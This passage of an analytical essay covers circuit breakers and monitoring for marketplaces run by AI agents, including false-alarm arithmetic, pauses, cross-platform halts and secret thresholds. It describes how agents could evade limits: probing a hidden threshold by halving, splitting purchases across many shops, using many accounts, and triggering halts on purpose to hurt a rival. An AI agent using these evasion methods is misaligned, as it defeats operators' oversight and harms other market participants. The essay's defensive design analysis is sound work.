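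An automated overseer would also need to choose the right intervention. *CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had models choose whether to limit a simulated crash by reducing traders' borrowing or by providing emergency buyers and sellers. Some models could first try the interventions in a laboratory version of the market. In an exploratory comparison, all four systems made better choices on average with the laboratory than without it. An operator could give its overseer a similar simulator, though a fast-moving crash might leave little time to use it.

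None of these experiments tests the full sequence of fees, rate limits, a pause and a review. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues recommend supervised pilots with limited tasks, such as managing a city's delivery vehicles or a university campus's energy supply.

### Why the first response should be mild

As with malicious skills on ClawHub, harmful sessions are likely to be so rare that most alerts are false. Suppose a marketplace has one million agent sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

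Harmful sessions flagged = 100 × 0.95 = 95

Harmless sessions flagged = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Total alerts = 95 + 9,999 = 10,094

The detector flags about 105 harmless sessions for each harmful one, so a response is worthwhile only if the damage it prevents per harmful session is at least 105 times the damage it causes per harmless one. The table uses invented costs for three responses.

| Response to every alert | Cost per harmless session | Total cost of false alarms per day | Damage it must prevent per harmful session |
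|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the payment by a few minutes | $0.10 | About $1,000 | $10.53 |
| Ask the customer to confirm | $1 | About $10,000 | $105 |
| Freeze the session until someone reviews it | $20 | About $200,000 | $2,105 |

A short delay is worthwhile even against minor fraud, while a freeze makes sense only if the typical harmful session would cause thousands of dollars of damage. A reversible response also gives the operator time for a second check. If that check is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent, about 90 harmful and 100 harmless sessions remain flagged. Nearly half of the flagged sessions are then harmful, so a freeze is much easier to justify.

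The second check also makes human review practical. At five minutes per alert, reviewing all 10,094 alerts in an eight-hour day would take about 105 people, while reviewing the 190 left after the second check would take two. But the two checks may share weaknesses, especially if both rely on the same language model. If the second check wrongly flagged half of the 9,999 harmless sessions instead of 1%, about 5,000 false alerts would remain, and fewer than 2% of the remaining alerts would be correct.

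A mild response is useful only if it prevents damage while the operator investigates. Slowing an agent's searches helps little if its next action is an irreversible payment, so the operator should delay the payment. An operator that already has strong evidence of theft should stop the agent immediately.

A market-wide pause needs a far lower rate of false alarms, because each false alarm affects everybody. A monitor that checked the market once a minute and was wrong once in 100,000 checks would still cause about five unnecessary pauses a year.

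### Different products, similar agents

The proposed signals partly make up for the lack of a common price to monitor in a shop, because an operator can count transactions whatever the agents are buying. Setting a threshold is harder, because a busy holiday may look like a runaway loop. US exchanges compare prices with the previous day's close, but the previous day's sales are a poor baseline for the first day of a promotion. *Distributional AGI Safety* gives no numerical thresholds, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge that even limits for individual agents are difficult to set.

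Reopening is also harder without an auction. If 50,000 agents are waiting when a pause ends, they may all place orders in the first second and set off another pause. Tomašev and colleagues call for safe procedures for resuming activity but do not describe them. An operator could let in 5,000 agents a minute over ten minutes, but it would need a fair way to choose who goes first when stock is limited.

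More fundamentally, a pause may work less well for agents because they may make the same decision after it as before, if most agents in the market use the same model and see the same information. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on a common model can share blind spots. The five-second pause in the 2010 flash crash gave other buyers time to return, but a pause in such a market would need to last long enough for people to intervene or for new information to reach the agents.

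### Agents on several platforms

A circuit breaker in one marketplace may simply send agents to another. It can also miss activity that agents spread across several sites. For example, if 30 shops each investigate orders of more than 100 graphics cards, a group of agents could buy 20 from each shop, 600 in total, without setting off an alert.

Reid and colleagues suggest measuring how often agents switch between marketplaces and pausing or slowing them if too many switch at once. This could work where the marketplaces have agreed to common rules and share their data. On the open internet, no operator mediates between all the participants, so no single party can see the whole pattern or stop it.

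They describe halts across platforms as an open problem. No standards body has brought operators together to organise one, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a halt that interrupted other companies' business. Stock exchanges avoid this uncertainty because they share a plan that the SEC has approved.

Tomašev and colleagues avoid part of the problem by assuming a controlled market in which every agent has a permanent identity tied to its legal owner. This would also make it harder to evade limits by using many agents. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. With an average of about 88 agents per owner, a limit on each agent would do little to limit the owner.

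### Hidden thresholds and deliberate halts

An agent that knows the threshold can stay just below it, so both groups want to keep the exact triggers secret. Tomašev and colleagues also want them to change. Secrecy alone would not be enough, because an agent that knew only that a fixed limit lay between 1 and 1,000 requests a minute could find it in about ten attempts by halving the range each time.

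Hidden triggers should also weaken the magnet effect, since traders cannot rush to act before a threshold they don't know. But secrecy makes it harder for an honest seller to avoid a suspension or show that it was a mistake. An operator could keep its thresholds secret and still tell a suspended seller which activity caused the alert, as EU law often requires.

Keeping the limit secret does not stop a rival from deliberately triggering a halt, because the rival can send far more requests than any plausible limit. Neither group gives a specific answer. Suppose a headphone seller wants to disrupt a competitor's weekend sale. It uses 50 accounts to send 50,000 requests, and the breaker slows the whole headphone category for an hour. At one cent a request, the attack costs $500. If it diverts $3,000 of profit to the seller's own website, the seller nets $2,500.

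Other parts of the DeepMind proposal could make this attack less attractive. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents deposit money before they take on high-stakes tasks, and lose it if an independent AI overseer finds that they acted maliciously or negligently. If each of the 50 accounts had to deposit $200, the attacker would risk $10,000. The attack would lose money on average if the chance of losing the deposits were above 25%. But deposits would burden small sellers, and an honest seller could lose one if the overseer treated a runaway loop as negligence.

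Slowing the 50 accounts would be safer than slowing the whole category. The operator could do this quickly if it knew that the accounts had the same owner. Otherwise, it could limit new accounts first, since an attacker would probably have created many of the 50 recently, but this would inconvenience genuine new customers.

A marketplace operator with its own shopping assistant competes with outside agents, and could gain from a halt that stopped them but left its own assistant running. Tomašev and colleagues warn that anyone who captured the market's controls could use them as a weapon. They want several independent bodies to have the power to investigate and intervene, but they leave open how to keep those bodies accountable.
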